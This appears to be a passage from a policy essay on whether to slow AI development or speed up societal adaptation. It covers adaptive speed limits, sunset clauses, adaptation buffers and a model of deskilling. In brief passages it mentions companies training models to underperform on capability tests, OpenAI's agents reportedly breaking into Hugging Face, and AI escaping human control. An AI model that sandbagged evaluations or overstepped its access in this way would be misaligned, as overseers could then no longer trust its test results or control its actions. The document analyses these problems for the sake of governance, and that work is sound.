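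The calculation includes only people who already exist. If the survival of future generations also matters, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a much longer delay. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, criticises *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper says that it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies there that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but thinks it is worth examining on its own.

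His paper also suggests that the timing of a delay matters more than its length. Safety researchers may learn fastest just after AGI becomes available, when they can test the actual system and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore often favours quick development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the developer may be unable to pause if racing has left it with a rival close behind. The pause could also become more dangerous if AI just short of AGI had already made it easier to build biological weapons or start a war.

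## Is it better to slow AI or to speed up adaptation?

In the opening section's toy calculation, AI's demands and society's safeguards both start at 10, and no gap opens if safeguards grow as fast as demands. A government could slow the growth of demands from five points a year to three, speed up the growth of safeguards from three to five, or bring both to four. These choices are equivalent in the calculation, but in practice they differ in what people must give up, how easily people can reverse them, and who has to agree.

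Some people at leading AI companies see slower progress as a way to gain time for adaptation. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, according to the text reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said that developers may have to slow down so that society can "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

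### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn about a technology by using it more widely, or by waiting and studying it at its present scale. Wider use may spread a harm that nobody can undo, while waiting delays the benefits. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a government should regulate a firm that learns in both ways.

In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody is certain which. The firm chooses a scale in each period and can never reduce it. It bears less of the harm than society does, or gains more from success. The government sets an *adaptive speed limit*, which lets the firm expand in each period up to a cap. This cap is the scale the government would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it knows at the time. The cap rises after good news and can stop rising after bad news.

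In a hypothetical case, a firm has a technology with a 20 percent chance of being bad. Each unit in use gives society a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is good and does 3 a year of harm if it is bad, but the firm bears only a third of that harm. The firm can start with a pilot of 10 units or launch all 100. After a year of use at either scale, everyone knows whether the technology is good.

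| Rule | Units in year 1 | Units in year 2 | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Permanent cap of 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Adaptive limit | 10 | 100 if good, 10 if bad | 76 |

Without a limit, the firm launches everything at once, because it expects to gain 120 from a full launch and 84 from starting with a pilot. The adaptive limit is better for society because a bad technology never gets past 10 units. The permanent cap avoids the same harm but loses nearly all of the benefit.

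Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. The guarantee holds however the firm learns, as long as it knows at least as much as the government, and for any preferences that make the firm more willing to take risks than society. In the worst case, the firm knows no more than the government, and society gets what the government could have achieved by running the technology itself, which is 76 in the example.

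A firm that knows more can use its knowledge only to stay below the cap. The firm worries less about harm than society does, so any news bad enough to hold it back would also make society want to hold back. If the firm in the example knew from the start whether the technology was good, it would never launch a bad one, and the expected value to society would rise to 88. But the cap would still make a firm that knows its technology is good wait a year before expanding, which would reduce the value to society by 90.

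A tax could also persuade the firm to start with a pilot, but the government would need to know how much of the harm the firm bears. In the example, a first-year tax of just over 0.4 on each unit beyond the pilot is enough. If the firm bore none of the harm, the tax would have to be twice as high, but the cap would stay the same.

The second theorem also assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible scales. The adaptive limit is then the only *time-consistent* rule among those that guarantee the best worst case for both learning and preferences. This means the government could never switch to another rule that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects the government to change the rule may expand or hold back now to influence the change.

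Waiting is more valuable if people can use the time to make a bad technology safe. In an extension of the model, a bad technology may become good over time, and is no more likely to do so at a large scale than at a small one. Suppose that people have a 50 percent chance of fixing a bad technology during the first year if only the pilot is running, but a 10 percent chance if all 100 units are. The adaptive limit is then worth 89 to society and the full launch 48, so the advantage of the limit grows from 36 to 41. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that both results still hold if the limit is adjusted for such repairs.

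### Gradual adoption, one industry at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology rather than how quickly one firm should expand it. In their model, people learn whether the technology is harmful only by waiting. If it is harmful, it causes a disaster at an unknown date that does not depend on how many industries use it. Each year without a disaster therefore makes it slightly more likely that the technology is safe.

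In their illustration, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimated chance of harm falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. A disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one. The best plan starts with the industries where the damage would be smallest. It reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

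If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster, because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster progress also makes the distant benefits so large that losing a few early years of them matters less. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt it faster.

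These figures are unsuitable as a timetable for AI because they depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from using the technology. If a small pilot can reveal in one year what would otherwise take 20 years to learn, early use in a few low-risk industries is worthwhile, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. Acemoglu and Lensman leave the study of such experiments to future work. They add that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

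Firms in the model adopt AI too quickly because they ignore part of the damage they cause to others. A separate tax for each industry could correct this. A single tax for all industries slows adoption but cannot change which industries adopt first, which is a problem if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a *regulatory sandbox*, in which low-risk industries adopt freely and high-risk ones have to wait. Such rules slow the use of AI without slowing its development, so they work better against harms that build up through mass use than against harms that a few users can cause.

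### Turning a cap into a rule

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the technology has a single scale that the government can observe, and no firm exceeds the cap. AI has no such scale, and companies can hide much of their work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, describes four kinds of limit that might work. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

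| Limit | Example | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares | 70 percent of computing power for customers, 25 percent for safety research | How companies use their computing power |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models at least nine months old | Which models do the research |
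| Risk cap | At most a 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The first three are easier to check but only loosely related to danger. A company could serve customers with an unsafe model and still comply with the pause. The risk cap targets the danger directly, but it relies on outside assessors to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press the assessors to find little risk, and that a hostile government could use such judgments to punish a company it disliked.

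Companies could also evade the simpler limits. If they had to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety research, they might relabel ordinary research as safety work. The AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of their safety work, with few exceptions, so that a company that relabeled its research would give its discoveries to competitors. If a limit depended on test scores, a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks inspectors could detect this by training the models further on the same tasks and searching the company's research for signs of deception. The inspectors would need about as much access as an employee has.

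Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also has only one firm and one government. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. An American limit could therefore gain roughly a year, while an agreement between the two countries might gain years or even decades. Such an agreement would need inspectors both governments trust and a way to find hidden data centres.

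Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that their theorems do not settle where the limits should be or who should decide. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. An adaptive limit should respond to evidence like this, but it can only do so if the government learns of the break-in, and California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report it.

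### Avoid, defend, remedy

Limits on dangerous capabilities tend to weaken as those capabilities become cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time of the paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model at that level would have to watch more and more small developers.

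Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend more work on *adaptation*, which they define as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They divide the path to harm into a dangerous use, the first harm it causes and the wider damage that follows. People can make the use less likely (avoidance), stop it from causing the first harm (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

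Suppose someone uses AI to send voters messages in a candidate's voice that give the wrong election date. The first harm occurs when voters believe the messages, and the wider damage comes when they miss the vote.

| Stage | Possible response | Invented figures without responses | With responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Criminal penalties, checks that social media accounts belong to people | 100 attempts | 50 attempts |
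| Defend | Tools that verify genuine recordings, public warnings | 20 percent fool voters | 10 percent |
| Remedy | Public investigation, or in extreme cases a new election | 10,000 lost votes for each success | 5,000 |
| Total | | 200,000 lost votes | 25,000 |

Each response only halves the problem at its own stage, but together the three cut the total by seven-eighths, so none has to be perfect. Some remedies already exist, since Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. The combined reduction would be smaller if one failure weakened every stage, for example if voters stopped believing both official warnings and investigators.

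Bernardi and colleagues propose a three-step cycle for keeping such defences up to date. People identify and assess a risk, choose among possible responses, then carry one out and measure whether it works. They call a society's capacity to repeat this cycle its *resilience*. The last step often fails even when the risk is clear. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. With AI, officials may not understand the response, the responsible agency may lack staff, or several countries may have to act together.

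### Adaptation buffers

The cycle is useful only if people can complete it before a dangerous capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the interval between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this interval, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

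Suppose a dangerous use of AI costs $1 million when it first becomes possible, and many criminals could afford it at $1,000. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for reaching a fixed benchmark score, the buffer before those criminals can afford it lasts about two years and eight months. If the cost falls 169-fold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the buffer lasts about 16 months.

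Slowing the most advanced developers would delay the start of the buffer but would not necessarily lengthen it, because its length depends on how fast other people can copy or afford a capability after it appears. Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can keep new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities before they appear. In the example, a reliable forecast six months in advance would give defenders more than three years to prepare.

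In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. The disclosure gave software makers warning before the public could use the model. Such warning is sufficient only if the slowest defenders also act in time.

Toner accepts that some buffers may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Several threats could also arrive at once and require the same experts. She is much less hopeful that adaptation will help against AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of dealing with machines smarter and more capable than they are.

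### Laws that expire, reopen or delegate

Even a good warning is of little use if the law takes ten years to change. Laws usually stay in force until they are repealed, and the study of American state referendums found that most policies that narrowly passed were still in force a century later. A *sunset clause* reverses this default by making a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it.

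Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress created surveillance powers and attached sunset clauses to some of them. It made most of those powers permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the others, including one used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. A leak revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the power was about to expire. The sunset clause forced a vote, but the leak provided the information that changed the result. For AI, a sunset clause would work better alongside rules that make companies disclose what has happened since the law passed.

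A *review trigger* requires officials to reconsider a rule at a certain time or after a certain event. Since 1977, American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards at least every five years. The agency changed the ozone standard in 1979, 1997, 2008 and 2015. In 1993, after campaigners had sued over the delay, it completed a review and left the standard unchanged. A deadline does not guarantee that a review will happen on time, but it gives outsiders grounds to sue if it is late.

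Legislators could tie reviews of AI rules to gains in AI capability instead of fixed dates. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI capability would rise 42 points between reviews held every three years. A review after every ten points would come about every nine months, and sooner if progress sped up. But an agency that needs a year to finish a review would fall further behind with each one.

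*Delegated rule-making* lets an agency write or change detailed rules without a new law. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's computing threshold this way. But delegation can merely move the delay from the legislature to the agency. In 2022 the US Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks and left the details to an agency. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

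Legislators can also decide what happens if the agency is late. Under a proposed American framework discussed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a government centre would test advanced models before release, but a developer could release its model if the centre missed a deadline. If companies submitted 15 models in a quarter and the centre could test ten, five would go untested.

American drug law once had a similar rule. From 1938, a company could sell a new medicine after 60 days unless the agency objected. A reviewer kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress required the agency's approval before any sale, so a slow agency now delays useful medicines instead of letting untested ones through. Neither rule makes the agency faster, but companies that have to wait for approval have a reason to support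 a larger budget for testing.

### Does AI make people better at adapting?

If AI sped up institutions as much as it sped up its own development, the gap between the two would not have to widen. AI can already help with some of the work. In a 2025 trial, the British government's Consult tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with nearly the same results as officials who did it by hand. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

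These results concern single steps, but adaptation depends on the whole process. Suppose a new regulation takes 36 months, including six months of reading comments and drafting. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the regulation still takes almost 31 months. Most of the remaining time goes to negotiation, votes, court challenges and training inspectors. AI forecasts could save more time by letting officials start earlier. Chan and colleagues note that the benefit depends on the order in which AI abilities arrive. Forecasts of attacks, for example, help most if AI can produce them before it can help carry out the attacks.

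*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) argues that AI can also weaken people's ability to adapt. People get better at solving unfamiliar problems by diagnosing problems themselves, testing alternatives and correcting their mistakes. If AI supplies the answer immediately, they lose that practice. A doctor who always accepts a program's diagnosis may work faster for years and then struggle with a new disease that the program does not recognise.

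In Battu's model, adaptive capacity z runs from 0 to 1, and s measures how much people explore problems for themselves. In the version with the simplest mathematics, capacity changes at the rate

dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

The first term is the capacity people build through practice, at a rate set by η. It contains z² because practice is more productive where mentors, good routines and earlier skills already exist. The second term is the capacity they lose without practice, at a rate set by ρ. AI use, a, reduces exploration. Battu's illustration uses η = 4, ρ = 1 and s = 0.85 − 0.6a.

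| AI use (a) | Exploration (s) | Capacity where a skilled group settles | Capacity below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | None above zero | Always collapses |

Moderate AI use lowers capacity to a stable level, but once use passes about 0.58, no stable level remains and capacity is lost. This is threshold tipping, because it depends on how much people use AI and would happen however slowly they increased their use. Slower adoption would help only if people noticed the decline and stopped in time. They might not notice, because they would still do well on familiar tasks.

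Battu stresses that the damage can outlast its cause, but in this illustration people who give up AI entirely recover unless capacity has fallen almost to zero, below 0.05. If they only cut their use to 0.5, they need a capacity above 0.29 to recover. Below these levels, they would have to rebuild their skills deliberately, for instance through apprenticeships or protected time for practice.

The result reverses if AI makes people explore more. A program could show its diagnosis only after the doctor has entered one, or list three explanations for the doctor to test. The same model could therefore strengthen or weaken the capacity to adapt, depending on how an organisation uses it.

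The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. Battu cites a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. He also cites a 2026 study which found that AI tools expanded individual scientists' impact but narrowed the focus of science. Both findings fit the model, but neither study measured how well people adapted to a new problem afterwards. Battu proposes testing this directly by giving teams the same AI through different interfaces, then taking it away and setting them an unfamiliar task. Until researchers run such tests, a government that relies on AI to adapt faster should regularly check how well its staff manage without it.

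### What each approach costs and who must agree

| | Limits on AI's speed | Faster adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Later benefits and lost revenue | Public and private spending, and sometimes lost privacy |
| How easily people can reverse it | Quickly on paper, but progress may then jump | Easy for spending, harder for new powers and skills |
| Who must cooperate | Leading developers, and rival countries for a long delay | Many separate organisations, most of which can start alone |

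Many adaptive measures are worthwhile even if the feared AI capability never arrives. Backup power helps a hospital in a storm as well as after a cyberattack. A limit on AI has no such side benefit if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But some adaptive measures have drawbacks. Checking that every social media account belongs to a real person would make it harder to speak anonymously, and emergency measures can last a long time, as the surveillance powers adopted in 2001 show.

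Governments can lift a limit on AI development in a day, and progress that built up during the pause may then arrive all at once. The AI Futures Project considers this a greater danger after a long international slowdown than after a domestic one.

International limits are also hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, although those weapons depend on enriched uranium, which governments can try to control. Adaptation does not need a treaty, so a city can prepare to restore its power grid whatever China does. However, adaptation requires thousands of utilities and hospitals to act, while a limit on the most advanced models may involve only a few companies.

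Slowing AI and speeding up adaptation depend on each other. Gan shows this in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which a government promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a cap and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. With all of a company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises under any rule.

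Gan's main plan is to do safety research first and then repeat the original path of development. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay, an eighth of its power equals half of what it had a year earlier. It can develop at the original pace with that eighth and spend the rest on safety research or customers. In one version, all the spare power goes to safety. At the lowest research productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the service's value over five years. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan that affects customers least reduces that value by only 4.1 percent.

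These percentages rest on judgment, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The scenario still shows why better safety research reduces the downsides of a limit. Better inspectors also reduce them, because a government that can measure danger accurately does not have to hold back safe models along with dangerous ones.

Governments can build the capacity to regulate AI before they decide whether to slow it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. This avoids unnecessary limits, but it assumes that governments will recognise the danger in time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that early policy measures are already at least a year behind AI. The AI Futures Project would go further and have governments try moderate limits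 now, so that officials learn how to enforce limits before they need strict ones.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that democratic governments, not a single company, should decide how fast AI develops. That would give the decision more legitimacy but also subject it to the delays of ordinary lawmaking. Legislators could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on what evidence would lead them to impose a limit and what would lead them to lift it.

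Whether to prioritise slowing AI or speeding up adaptation depends on the danger. If a harmful capability is already cheap and widespread, it is too late to limit the most advanced models, and the main options are to defend against the harm and repair the damage. If no defence is possible, the priority is to stop anyone from building the capability. A limit is most useful when a defence is possible but unfinished and only a few developers can build the dangerous system. The limit should still let defenders use the best existing models, because a hospital that has to find its security flaws without them will need a longer delay.
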